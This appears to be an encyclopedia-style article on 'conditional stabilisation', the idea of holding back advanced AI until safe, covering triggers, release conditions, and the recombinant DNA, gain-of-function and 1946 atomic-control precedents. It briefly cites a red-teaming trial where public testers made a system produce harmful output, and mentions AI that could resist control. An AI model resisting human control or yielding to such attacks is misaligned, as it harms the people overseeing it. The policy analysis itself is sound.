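# Conditional stabilisation: holding back advanced AI until a safe transition is possible

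## What conditional stabilisation means

Conditional stabilisation is a goal for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A world that meets it can restrain a dangerous technology in time to prevent a catastrophe, and keeps the restraint in place until stated conditions hold. The phrase comes from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), whose first version dates from 2016. The paper is about superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The three researchers, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that such AI might arrive this century and asked what good policy would look like if it did.

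Few participants in the current debate use the phrase "conditional stabilisation", but many want much the same thing under another name. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes about preserving governments' option to restrain AI development if they come to think it necessary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, uses the term "off switch" in the *Summary* of its governance research for an ability to monitor and restrict AI development.

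### The problem of the race

Competing developers may each take risks that none of them would choose if all could slow down together. In an example with invented numbers, two companies are each trying to build a superintelligent system first. Winning is worth 100, while losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. If both companies test carefully, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 1%, so each can expect 49.5. If only one skips the tests, it has a 90% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so it can expect 81 and its careful rival 9. If both skip the tests, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 20%, so each can expect 40.

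Each company does better by skipping the tests, whether its rival runs them (81 against 49.5) or skips them (40 against 9). So both skip, and each gets 40 instead of the 49.5 it would have got if they could have held each other to the tests. Everyone outside the two companies faces the same 20% risk with no chance of the prize.

Bostrom and colleagues describe this dynamic qualitatively. Developers who compete to be first may spend less on safety research, refuse to delay in order to install and test control methods, and reject methods that need extra computation or reduce the system's performance. People outside the competition also bear the risk, and the paper gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.

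By July 2026, people inside the industry were describing their own position in similar terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of companies at the frontier, meaning the most capable current AI models and the firms that build them. The signatories say every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The acceleration they fear comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the frontier, so that the world would have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to use that option yet.

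### Starting a restraint and ending one

The original definition has an "if" and a "then". If a catastrophic failure of global coordination would follow without drastic measures, then someone takes those measures "in time to avert catastrophe". Bostrom and colleagues name three means that might have to be available:

- a singleton, which is a world order with one decision-making agency at its highest level
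- intensive global surveillance
- strict suppression of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge

A footnote allows for narrower versions, such as central control of the one dangerous technology, or monitoring good enough to catch and stop any attempt to use it for destruction. The race between developers is only one of the failures that stabilisation is meant to prevent. Another is the discovery of a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. Restraining a handful of companies would do little against such a weapon, and monitoring would have to cover almost everyone.

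The trigger condition is the event or finding that starts the restraint. It is hard to apply because it depends on what would happen if nobody acted, which nobody can observe in advance. The obvious approach is to use evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A government could step in when a model shows dangerous abilities in a test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, takes a more pessimistic view of such tests. It argues that AI researchers have no reliable way to predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so limits must come early and err on the side of caution.

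Barnett gives a physical reason for not waiting until a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, while the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and a state that deletes a model's files cannot easily prove to its rivals that no copy survives. Waiting therefore means starting restraint after the training run, which is the easiest stage to restrain.

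The definition leaves out the release condition, which is what someone must show or build before the restraint ends. Most proposals to limit AI development envisage some kind of end, but Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that how to reach it has received little attention, because early work concentrated on the restrictions themselves. The most clearly worded release condition is in a one-sentence statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The prohibition would apply from the start, without a trigger.

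The definition from Bostrom and colleagues puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants drastic measures to show that catastrophe would follow without them, while the 2025 statement puts it on anyone who wants to build superintelligence to show that it is safe. Both lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When it isn't, which is roughly the present situation, developers may continue under the older wording but must stop under the newer one. Much of the disagreement over particular proposals is about which of these should be the default.

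### Five questions for any restraint

The two halves together raise five questions about any plan to hold back a technology: what starts the restraint, which activity it restrains, who enforces it, what ends it, and who bears the burden.

A company can also answer them in its own safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with clearly committing to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk if the company cannot reduce that risk. It also faults Meta for giving too little detail on how development would stop and for not addressing the withdrawal of models already in use.

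| Question | Bostrom and colleagues' definition | The 2025 statement | Meta's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophe would otherwise follow | None; applies at once | A model reaches critical risk that Meta cannot reduce |
| Restrained activity | The dangerous technology or knowledge | Developing superintelligence | Developing the model in question |
| Enforcer | "Some actor or actors" | Not named | Meta itself |
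| Release condition | None given | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Sufficient safeguards |
| Who bears the cost | Left to the paper's other goals | Not named | Meta, and customers who wait |

Which activity to restrict depends partly on what outsiders can measure. Many proposals limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, because large training runs need large data centres that inspectors can find. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability, and the relation between the two changes. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 81 units of compute today would take one unit in four years at the low estimate, or in about thirteen months at the high estimate. A fixed limit on compute therefore weakens over time unless governments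 keep lowering it or also restrict algorithmic research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists bans on specified lines of algorithmic research and a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips among the possible measures.

When a competitor would enforce a slowdown, the question of how to enforce it is hard to separate from the question of who loses by it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was then winning the race, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The objection applies even if Amodei was sincere, because whoever leads when a restraint begins has less to lose from it than the companies behind, and so has less reason to notice when the terms are unfair.

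Enforcement between states also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Without it, each government has to fear that its rival is still training advanced AI, and the race resumes secretly.

### What might count as a release condition

Negotiators would find few earlier treaties to copy when writing release conditions. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015 and found none that states the conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly regulate what happens when one country wants to leave early. Finke then graded possible release conditions for an AI agreement on four criteria, in descending order of weight: whether they track the real level of risk, whether they leave each country enough of its sovereignty,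 whether the parties could agree that the conditions had been met, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. The more closely a condition tracks the risk, the harder it tends to be to verify. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers can spend the time before it preparing to surge ahead.

One kind of condition is a technical safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough to build or use. The evidence might be a mathematical proof about the system's behaviour, a full account of the concepts it computes with, or its record in tests where people try to make it misbehave. Such a condition addresses the system's safety more directly than other kinds do, but it is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues in which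 paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system then entered a challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that used the first trial as its release condition would have allowed the system's release despite these weaknesses.

The parties could rely on expert consensus by appointing a council of specialists and relaxing the limits when it approves. They would still have to decide what to ask the council. Finke considers having it estimate the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, but expects governments to resist this. One government may worry more about mass unemployment than about runaway systems, and another may accept more risk than the council does. The parties would also have to agree on who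 counts as an expert, since so many specialists work for the companies under restraint.

Public consent matters separately because people who bear a risk have a claim to be asked about it, whatever the experts conclude. A majority might refuse superintelligence even if engineers had shown it to be controllable, because of what it would do to their work or their place in the world. The 2025 statement requires "strong public buy-in" but gives no measure of it. A referendum, a legislative vote and a series of opinion polls could all qualify, yet give different answers. It is also unclear which countries' publics count when the risk is global.

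Working verification is a more modest condition. The parties hold development back until they can check on one another, then let it proceed under inspection. Barnett observes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, so the parties could later use the monitoring built for a halt to supervise cautious development. Finke reports that the draft treaty has a condition that goes further, the creation of a single AI project under global monitoring. Finke grades it high for verifiability and low for precedent, and warns that any state whose membership was required could keep the restraint in force by staying out. Working verification is also little evidence of safety, because two governments can each see what the other is building without either knowing how to control it.

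Finke's own recommendation is a time-limited compromise. The limits would hold for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them, and a country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or end it. The limits could therefore end because diplomats failed to agree, without anyone having shown that lifting them was safe.

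### The goals it has to live with

Bostrom and colleagues listed conditional stabilisation among twelve goals. They claimed that each deserves more weight during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary politics, however much weight a person gives it today. They did not rank the twelve, and several conflict with holding back AI.

The clearest case is expeditious progress, which means that safe superintelligence should very probably arrive eventually and that its benefits should come soon. A restraint may serve the first aim by preventing a disaster along the way, but it works against the second because every year of delay hurts people who are ill or poor now. A restraint that could never be lifted would defeat both aims, which is why the release condition matters so much.

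Non-turbulence means avoiding the losses from chaos and conflict when change outruns institutions, leading to rushed regulation, weakened agreements and outdated plans. An unrestrained race would produce turbulence, and so might restraint improvised by a government in an emergency. The goal of speed and decisiveness addresses the same problem, since international rules usually take years to negotiate and a trigger may leave only months. The paper therefore calls for the ability to decide and act quickly at a global level or, failing that, to slow the technology until slower institutions can cope. This second option is very close to what the employees asked for in 2026.

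Continuity concerns who ends up with what. The paper distinguishes two kinds of upheaval. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal. Permutation means that future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence. Four imaginary companies that share a market illustrate the difference (figures in per cent):

| Company | Today | After concentration | After permutation |
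|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 85 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 40 |

Concentration widens the gaps between companies but keeps their order, while permutation, in this extreme form, reverses the order and leaves the market exactly as unequal as before. Bostrom and colleagues add that different kinds of permutation have different winners. If one company will take everything, and each company's chance of being that one equals its present share, A can still expect 40 and D 10. If the companies' places are assigned at random, each can expect 25, so D gains at A's expense.

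Continuity means avoiding more turbulence or permutation than necessary. A restraint that froze market shares at 40, 30, 20 and 10 would meet that standard well, but company D would have good reason to resent it. The restraint would fix in place whatever advantage the leaders held when it began, which is called entrenchment, or lock-in if later generations cannot undo it. Frozen ranks can also lead to concentration. Suppose the rule forbids training any model larger than A's latest, and only A has had time to build one that size. A's share grows as it sells the model while the others are still raising money to catch up. By contrast, if nobody trusts a restraint, companies prepare to defect and governments change the rules in haste, causing both losses from turbulence and a good deal of permutation. Guarding hard against entrenchment will often make this instability worse, and vice versa.

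### Pause, pacing, moratorium and ban

Writers on AI policy use several words for holding the technology back, not always consistently. A pause is a temporary stop to some defined activity. The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, is a system for preventing only those training runs above an agreed threshold. A moratorium is a pause that an authority, or a whole profession, declares for everyone in a field, usually with a time limit or a condition. A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it.

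Pacing slows capability improvements without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers had to slow down.

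The labels are easily confused. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, reported the 2025 statement in its newsletter under the heading of a "moratorium", although the statement uses the word "prohibition". "Moratorium" is arguably the better word, since the signatories say what would lift the ban. The name of a measure also doesn't determine its effect. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI, even if it sat below the levels that companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Such a cap would pause training runs above the limit, but its effect on what AI can do would be closer to pacing, and that pace could turn out to be slower or faster than anyone intended.

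## Two pauses in biology that ended: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Two pauses in biology included a way to end them and did end, whereas none of the treaties Finke surveyed states when its purpose would be complete. In 1974 molecular biologists postponed some of the first genetic engineering experiments, then resumed them the next year under conditions they had largely written themselves. In 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017, once it had a policy for choosing which ones to fund, and ordered new restrictions on similar research in 2025.

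### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice foreign genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Their usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes as easy to grow, harmless in the laboratory and perhaps the best understood of all species. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped from a laboratory and settled in people's guts.

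Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had given up a plan to put tumour virus DNA into bacteria. Two years later, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he learned that other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the same thing. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and in July they published a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into them. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique and had as much to gain from it as anyone.

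They acknowledged that they had almost no experimental data on the hazards and that, because of the delay, some worthwhile experiments might never be done. They set a loose condition for ending the pause, asking scientists to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". But they also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a rough end date.

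Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists, but says that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, publication was most of the reward for doing an experiment, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

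The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California, with about 150 scientists and a number of lawyers and journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, but behind physical and biological barriers. Physical barriers, such as ventilated hoods and rooms with restricted entry, keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological barriers, such as bacteria too delicate to survive outdoors and plasmids that cannot move into other hosts, reduce the harm an escape could do.

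The participants then matched the barriers to the estimated risk, on a scale from minimal to high. Minimal-risk work needed little more than the usual precautions of a clinical laboratory, while high-risk work needed air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. They judged a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, too dangerous for any facility then available. They also agreed that protection should be strictest at the start and change as methods improved and knowledge of the risks grew.

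The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, specified a minimum combination for each class of permitted experiment, and prohibited a few classes. NIH enforces them through its grants. In a summary of planned changes, NIH (2026) describes them as "a term and condition of award" for the institutions it supports. Compliance was voluntary for companies that took no NIH money.

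NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. Tests had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and nobody had fallen ill from a recombinant organism. By the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only standard precautions. The moratorium had lasted about seven months, but the guidelines it led to are still in force after half a century. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

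The absence of accidents doesn't show whether the moratorium was needed. Containment may have prevented harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent. NIH was able to lower the barriers so far without ill effects, which suggests that the original fears were exaggerated. But nobody could have known this in 1974, and the moratorium delayed the field by less than a year.

Critics have objected more to who made the decision than to the decision itself. Most of the people who wrote the conditions would also work under them, and the organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed for regulation but describes its broader implications as "controversial".

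Some of the neighbours were not satisfied either. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. A panel of local residents studied the question for several months and recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. The residents reached a conclusion close to the scientists' own, which lends some support to the scientists' judgement but doesn't answer the complaint that people living near the laboratories should have had a say from the start.

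### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. The disputed experiments make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, these experiments became notorious in 2012, after two groups had enabled the bird flu virus H5N1 to pass between ferrets through the air. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed.

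The longer pause began with accidents in 2014. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) describes a series of safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and avian flu. These were routine handling mistakes, but they made officials less willing to trust laboratories with viruses that had been deliberately made more dangerous.

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The pause covered any project that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. Testing of natural viruses could continue, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently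 necessary for public health or national security.

The pause stopped work under contract but was voluntary for scientists with existing grants, according to answers to common questions that the U.S. Government (2014) published that November. It applied to every influenza virus, including mild ones, but not to computer modelling.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the eventual number as 21. *Nature* reported when the pause ended that NIH had later allowed ten of these to proceed, leaving eight projects on influenza and three on MERS without funding.

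The release condition was the adoption of a new federal policy, which the government planned to prepare through a series of reviews. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, would draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold public meetings on them. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis and an independent assessment of risks and benefits (NSABB, 2016). The consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out the assessment (Pandora Report, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens*, 2024).

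The plan allowed six months for the deliberations and three for writing the policy. The deliberations alone took 18 months, according to Lentzos and Evans (2016) in *Four steps to rebuild trust in biology*. The government took another 19 months to finish the policy. The pause was intended to last less than a year but lasted three years and two months.

The funding pause on gain-of-function research ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework for funding decisions. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) states that the framework was a condition for lifting the ban. It covers proposals to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that have been made more transmissible or more virulent and could probably cause a pandemic. An independent panel of experts first assesses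 a proposal's safety, risks, benefits and ethics, and HHS then considers whether to fund it. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the paused projects would also go through this review.

Anyone could verify this release condition by checking whether the government had published a policy. But the condition did not specify how safe the experiments had to be. Even a weak policy would have ended the pause, and a slow administration could prolong it without any new evidence of danger.

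Researchers complained from the start that the pause covered harmless or useful work. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that the announcement surprised many of them and left them unsure how to proceed, although the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch welcomed it. They complained partly because the pause's wording forbade making the viruses it covered more harmful in mammals. Mice do not easily catch MERS, so a laboratory that wants to test a vaccine in mice may first adapt the virus to infect them. The pause forbade this even if the change makes the virus no more dangerous to people.

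The ten projects that NIH let proceed also suggest that the original pause was too broad. NSABB's draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) concluded that only a small subset of such studies posed risks serious enough to need additional oversight. The reviews therefore identified a narrower set of studies to oversee, but researchers covered by the original pause had to wait for that result.

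### The 2025 order

The argument continued after the 2017 framework, and the COVID-19 pandemic made it more heated. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would take no new applications for such work and intended to suspend funding for existing projects.

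According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions also stopped some antibody research.

A permanent policy followed after more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that is capable of causing serious harm to society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can receive funding after a single independent body has reviewed it. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for federal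 life-science funding for up to five years.

Unlike the 2014 pause, the policy covers all biological agents. It exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless foreign entities of concern are involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than ban funding.

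NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets a release condition for the suspended projects but not for the prohibited research. The suspension will lift once agencies have published their guidance and the review body exists. Projects flagged as potentially dangerous can then go to review. For the prohibited category, the policy provides only for a general review at least every four years.

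Even the deadline for the guidance is uncertain. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance is due on either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the flagged research as paused.

Lipsitch, who had praised the 2014 pause, told reporters that the new policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, considered it an attempt to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer made a similar objection in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, arguing for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent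 disease. A cautious university will probably stop more research than the government intended, because the rule is so vague and the penalty is five years without funding.

| Question | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Order of 2025 and policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Scientists' fears about planned experiments | Accidents at federal laboratories | Long-standing fear of a leak, stronger after COVID-19 |
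| Restrained activity | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Enhancing influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Seven kinds of outcome, with any biological agent |
| Enforcer | Peers and, from 1976, NIH through its grants | Federal funding agencies | Federal funding agencies, with a five-year penalty |
| Release condition | An attempt to assess the hazards | Adoption of a federal policy | Guidance and a review body for suspended work; none for prohibited work |
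| Who bore the cost | Scientists who had planned the experiments | Researchers on 21 projects, for up to three years | Researchers on 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Recombinant DNA was a small field in 1974. Eleven people could speak for much of it, and 150 could settle the main questions in one conference. Frontier AI is also small in one sense, since only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. But Berg and the other signatories ran their own laboratories and could stop their own experiments, while most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cannot decide what their companies train. A promise from the heads of those companies would be closer to what Berg's group did, although they answer to investors.

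Both pauses relied mainly on control of public research funding, which plays little part in frontier AI. Private investors and customers pay for frontier models, so withholding research grants would barely slow the companies down. Even in biology, the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping dangerous research at every US institution would take further legislation, because a funding rule doesn't reach work that someone else pays for. This gap is marginal in biology, but it would include nearly all the important work in AI, so governments would have to act through licences, chips or data centres.

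Commercial rivalry was weak in 1974, though scientists competed to publish first. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, a year after Asilomar, so the moratorium came just before there was an industry to resist it. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should act early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. By that standard it is already too late in AI, since companies lead the research and compete hard for customers.

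Physical containment carries over to AI only in part. A company can train and test a model on isolated computers, much as a biologist works behind an air lock. But the company usually builds the model to sell access to it, whereas a laboratory never intends its enhanced virus to leave the building. Biological barriers are even harder to copy. Biologists could use a weak strain of *E. coli* because they wanted the gene and didn't need the bacterium to be hardy. In AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one that makes it useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them.

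In this respect, frontier AI resembles gain-of-function research more than recombinant DNA research. A virologist who wants to know whether a virus could become more transmissible may have to create the more transmissible version, because studying a weakened one would not settle the question. Recombinant DNA researchers could start under strict rules and relax them as harmless results accumulated, because an early mistake would probably have been small enough to learn from. The first serious mistake with a highly transmissible virus, or with an AI system able to resist control, could be the catastrophe that the restraint was meant to prevent.

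## A single controlling authority: the 1946 atomic plan and an AI monopoly

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country yet had, once an international authority controlled everything needed to make one. This went much further than the pauses in biology, where Berg's group asked laboratories to wait. The American plan would have taken the dangerous work away from governments and given it to a single owner. The Soviet Union refused. The same arguments over who should disarm first and who would oversee the controlling authority now apply to proposals for one dominant power to hold back AI.

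### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to decide what to propose for the international control of atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The best known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Two months later Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (UN) in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

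The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. The consultants chose ownership because they did not trust inspection alone. Most of the steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what the government meant to do with it. If only the authority could run such plants, an inspector who found anyone else running one would know it was a violation, whatever its purpose.

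Countries could still have power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would treat to make it useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that other scientists criticised denaturing at the time and that it does not work. The authority would also spread its own plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

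A government could still send soldiers to seize the plant on its territory. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to go to war with conventional weapons. The time a party would need to reach a forbidden capability after abandoning an agreement is now called breakout time. The consultants regarded their plan as a warning device and thought nobody could offer more.

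President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch went beyond a warning and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto such punishment in the Security Council, so he proposed that no country should have a veto in atomic matters.

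He explained the hurry by telling the commission that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. By spreading plants around the world, the authority would therefore have shortened the time each host country needed to make a bomb.

Even so, the veto was probably the wrong thing to fight over. Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could declare war on it with or without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic importance. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly back down.

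The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority its technical knowledge, but only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place. This release condition applied to the American arsenal, but the restraint on other countries had no end. The authority could redraw the line between dangerous and harmless work as science advanced, but the plan set no conditions for dissolving the authority.

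### Who disarms first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would consider how to enforce the ban only after it had taken effect, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
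|---|---|---|
| Early step | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | Governments ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up once controls work, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Inspection | Wide access for the authority's staff | Arranged later |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| If the plan collapses early | The United States has its bombs and new information about Soviet uranium | The United States has lost its bombs but kept its plants and expertise |

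Wallace compared the American plan to a card game. The Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research progress and of its uranium supply. The United States was asking to see both at once, and would then decide whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could abandon the process after the early stages having given up very little.

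The survey also had an innocent purpose, since nobody can control uranium without knowing where it is. Before Baruch took over, the consultants had already listed it as a necessary first step. Wu reports that they had not wanted to write about stages, because they feared that a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union and make the plan look American. Acheson's committee insisted that they include them. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. He believed that if the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power.

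The consultants therefore added a section to reassure American readers. During the transition, the United States would still have all the working plants and the people who knew how to run them, so it would be ahead if the system broke down. A Soviet reader could take the same passage as proof that the plan preserved the American lead.

The Americans replied that the Soviet sequence was worse. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Baruch asked publicly why America alone should make sacrifices. They had a point, because the United States would have destroyed its weapons in exchange for a promise that nobody could yet check. Soviet negotiators wanted to destroy the existing bombs, but the Americans pointed out that the real danger was the nuclear fuel inside, which only a working system of control could keep out of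 new bombs.

But the Americans never said when they would give up their bombs, only that it would be at the stage when safeguards "provided security for all participating States". The UN commission would decide when each stage was complete, and ten of its twelve members usually supported the American position. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory first and then rely on that majority to require the United States to give up its bombs.

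A compromise was at least imaginable. Acheson's covering letter had left open whether the United States would stop making bombs at the outset or later. A halt in production on the day the survey began would have required a concession from each side at the start, while leaving the United States its existing bombs as insurance, but Baruch offered no such compromise.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan was not adopted because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

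A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb and opposed having foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the project. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no urgent need for a deal. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Even if both had negotiated in good faith, inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them a great deal about Soviet defences while only they had atomic bombs.

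### Using a lead to stop everyone else

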